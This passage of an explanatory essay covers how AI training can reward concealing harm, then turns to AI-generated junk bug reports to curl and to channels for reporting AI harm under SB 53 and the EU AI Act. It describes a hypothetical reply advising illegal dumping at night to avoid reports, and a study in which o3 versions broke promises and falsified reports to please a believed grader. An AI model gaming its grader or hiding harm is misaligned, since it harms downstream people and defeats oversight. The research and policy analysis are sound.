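A model can lower its expected penalty by doing less harm or by making reports less likely. Suppose that in a third reply, reply C, the model tells the homeowner to pour the thinner down the drain after dark. This is as convenient as reply A and does the same damage, but people downstream report it only 0.4% of the time. Reply C's average score is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, compared with −9 for reply A and 0 for the trip to the depot. Training would favour reply C even if the model doesn't understand what a report is.

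A model that does understand may go further, because it can work out what its grader will reward in situations it has never met. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

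In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
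| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models chose the grader's preferred option more often as training went on, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. How they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

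A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5, also trained to cheat, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These experiments did not involve outsiders' reports, and the o3 versions were not the product OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have affected the models in ways other than changing their beliefs about the grader. But the results are directly relevant to the people along the stream. If a model is considerate only because it believes a grader rewards consideration, it has no reason to be considerate when it expects that nobody will ever report the harm.

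Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not solve this. A model that correctly guesses its graders' wishes can earn the same rewards as one that shares its developers' goals, so the training cannot distinguish between them.

A developer can at least ensure that hiding a harm lowers a reply's score, by deducting more for the concealment than for the harm itself. American prosecutors do something similar when they charge shipping companies over false records because they cannot charge them over the dumping. If the developer deducted a further 10, divided by the inspection rate, whenever a random inspection found reply C's advice to wait until dark, reply C would score −9.8 on average, even before any deduction for the pollution. This works only while inspectors can recognise concealment, and a more capable model may conceal harm more subtly.

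### Reports that cost nothing to write

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have experience with machine-written reports. Curl runs on billions of devices, and a small team of mostly volunteers maintains it. From 2019 the project paid a *bug bounty*, a reward for anyone who reported a security flaw. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post by lead developer Daniel Stenberg on daniel.haxx.se, the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each.

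More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws. In 2025 the share dropped below 5%, as people sent in long, plausible but false reports written by AI. Debunking them took time and wore the maintainers down. They ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, partly because the money attracted people who lost nothing by being wrong.

Casey and Niblett's point about the cost of suing also explains why cheap reports are hard to deter. If the reward is $100 and a report costs one cent, reporting is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only about one in 10,000. A refundable deposit of $10 would raise that threshold to about 9%. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments are hard to manage and because a fee would put off some people with real findings. A fee would also stop anyone along the stream from reporting, since each of them loses only 0.05 from reply A.

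Later events complicate the case against rewards. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had stopped and 15% to 16% of reports were again real. But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, although nobody was paying for them, and nearly all showed signs of AI. AI tools had also improved, so the end of the bounty may not explain the better quality. For every 100 reports in 2025, about 5 of them real, maintainers would now receive 200, of which about 30 would be real and 170 would not. They would get six times as many reports of real flaws but would also have almost 80% more false reports to reject.

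By summer the workload was too much for them, so they refused all reports in July. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at having time to work on the program again. When they reopened, seven reports arrived in the first week, one of which identified a real but minor flaw, according to lists.haxx.se (2026). The respite did not last, and since October 26 the project has handled all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping others will share the work, even though attackers can read the discussion too. Stenberg complains on daniel.haxx.se that AI models keep finding combinations of settings that nobody would use.

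But some machine-assisted reports are very valuable. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare circumstances have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included everything the maintainers needed to reproduce the problem.

That kind of proof is harder to provide for harm to outsiders. A maintainer can run code to see whether it fails, but a developer has no equally direct way to check a moving account of a polluted stream. A rival company could also produce 10,000 such accounts for $100. Developers could ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a water test from an accredited laboratory, but most real victims wouldn't have any. Developers could instead treat a surge of reports as a reason to take their own measurements, and deduct nothing until the results arrive.

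### Where people can report AI harm today

Developers already run channels for reporting *flaws*, a broad term for behaviour that breaks a system's safety or security rules or has other undesirable effects. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and researchers often did not know which one to use. Most of the developers' own forms deal with security weaknesses and leave little room to report bad advice about a neighbour's stream.

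Longpre and colleagues built a common form that accepts any kind of flaw, requires six answers and can send one report to many organisations at once. It includes a question about whether the flaw has already harmed people, rights or property. The form would save effort for a researcher who has found a problem, but a person who does not know that AI was involved still wouldn't use it.

The public can also submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Most submissions are news articles, so a journalist usually has to report a harm before it enters the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that incident reporting laws require companies that develop, supply or use AI to report, while some researchers want governments to also support voluntary reports from the public.

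Two recent laws protect insiders. The first is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025. It applies to developers of the most powerful models. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, such as a false statement about the company's safety measures. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may also report "catastrophic" risks when no law has been broken. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell the board about their reports every quarter.

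SB 53 would do little for absent third parties. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping control. Advice that cost ten million people $200 each would do $2 billion of damage, but across millions of separate conversations. The law also excludes contractors, and developers usually hire annotators through outside vendors. It offers informants no reward, and the state's fine for retaliating against them is at most $10,000, although they can also sue for damages.

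The European Union's AI Act has separate channels for insiders and the public. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of AI models or certain AI systems. A vendor's annotators could qualify. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, informants should normally hear within three months what the authorities have done. Until August 2, 2026, EU law did not automatically protect informants from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

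Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not to complain that a company has broken the Act's main rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that builds its own product on such a model can complain about these rules through the Commission's separate *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. So the Act gives that company a way to complain about the model's provider that it does not give to people who live downstream of a storm drain. Those people could complain about some AI systems, but only if they thought that someone had broken the Act, and advice to use the drain may not break it.

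### Whether any developer trains on outsiders' complaints

No developer appears to have published an account of feeding complaints from outsiders into its training. The documented cases all involve feedback from the product's users, such as the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used for GPT-4o and the Love reactions Meta collected. Longpre and colleagues describe how flaw reports reach developers and how organisations share them, but do not describe any use of them as a reward. Developers publish little about complaints or training, so they may well retrain a model after a serious report without saying so.

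Mengesha and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about how their products perform after release. This could encourage providers to estimate how many harmed people stayed silent, but the Act does not specify how to analyse the data, so a provider might only count complaints.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms used by city governments, shows how complaints can fail to reach a system's developers. In the case it examines, a resident can complain about a decision, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker in charge. The companies behind the software share incident reports, but according to the documents, nobody tracks error rates. The city may therefore settle each complaint separately without noticing that the same fault has harmed many residents, in which case nobody asks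 the developers to correct it.
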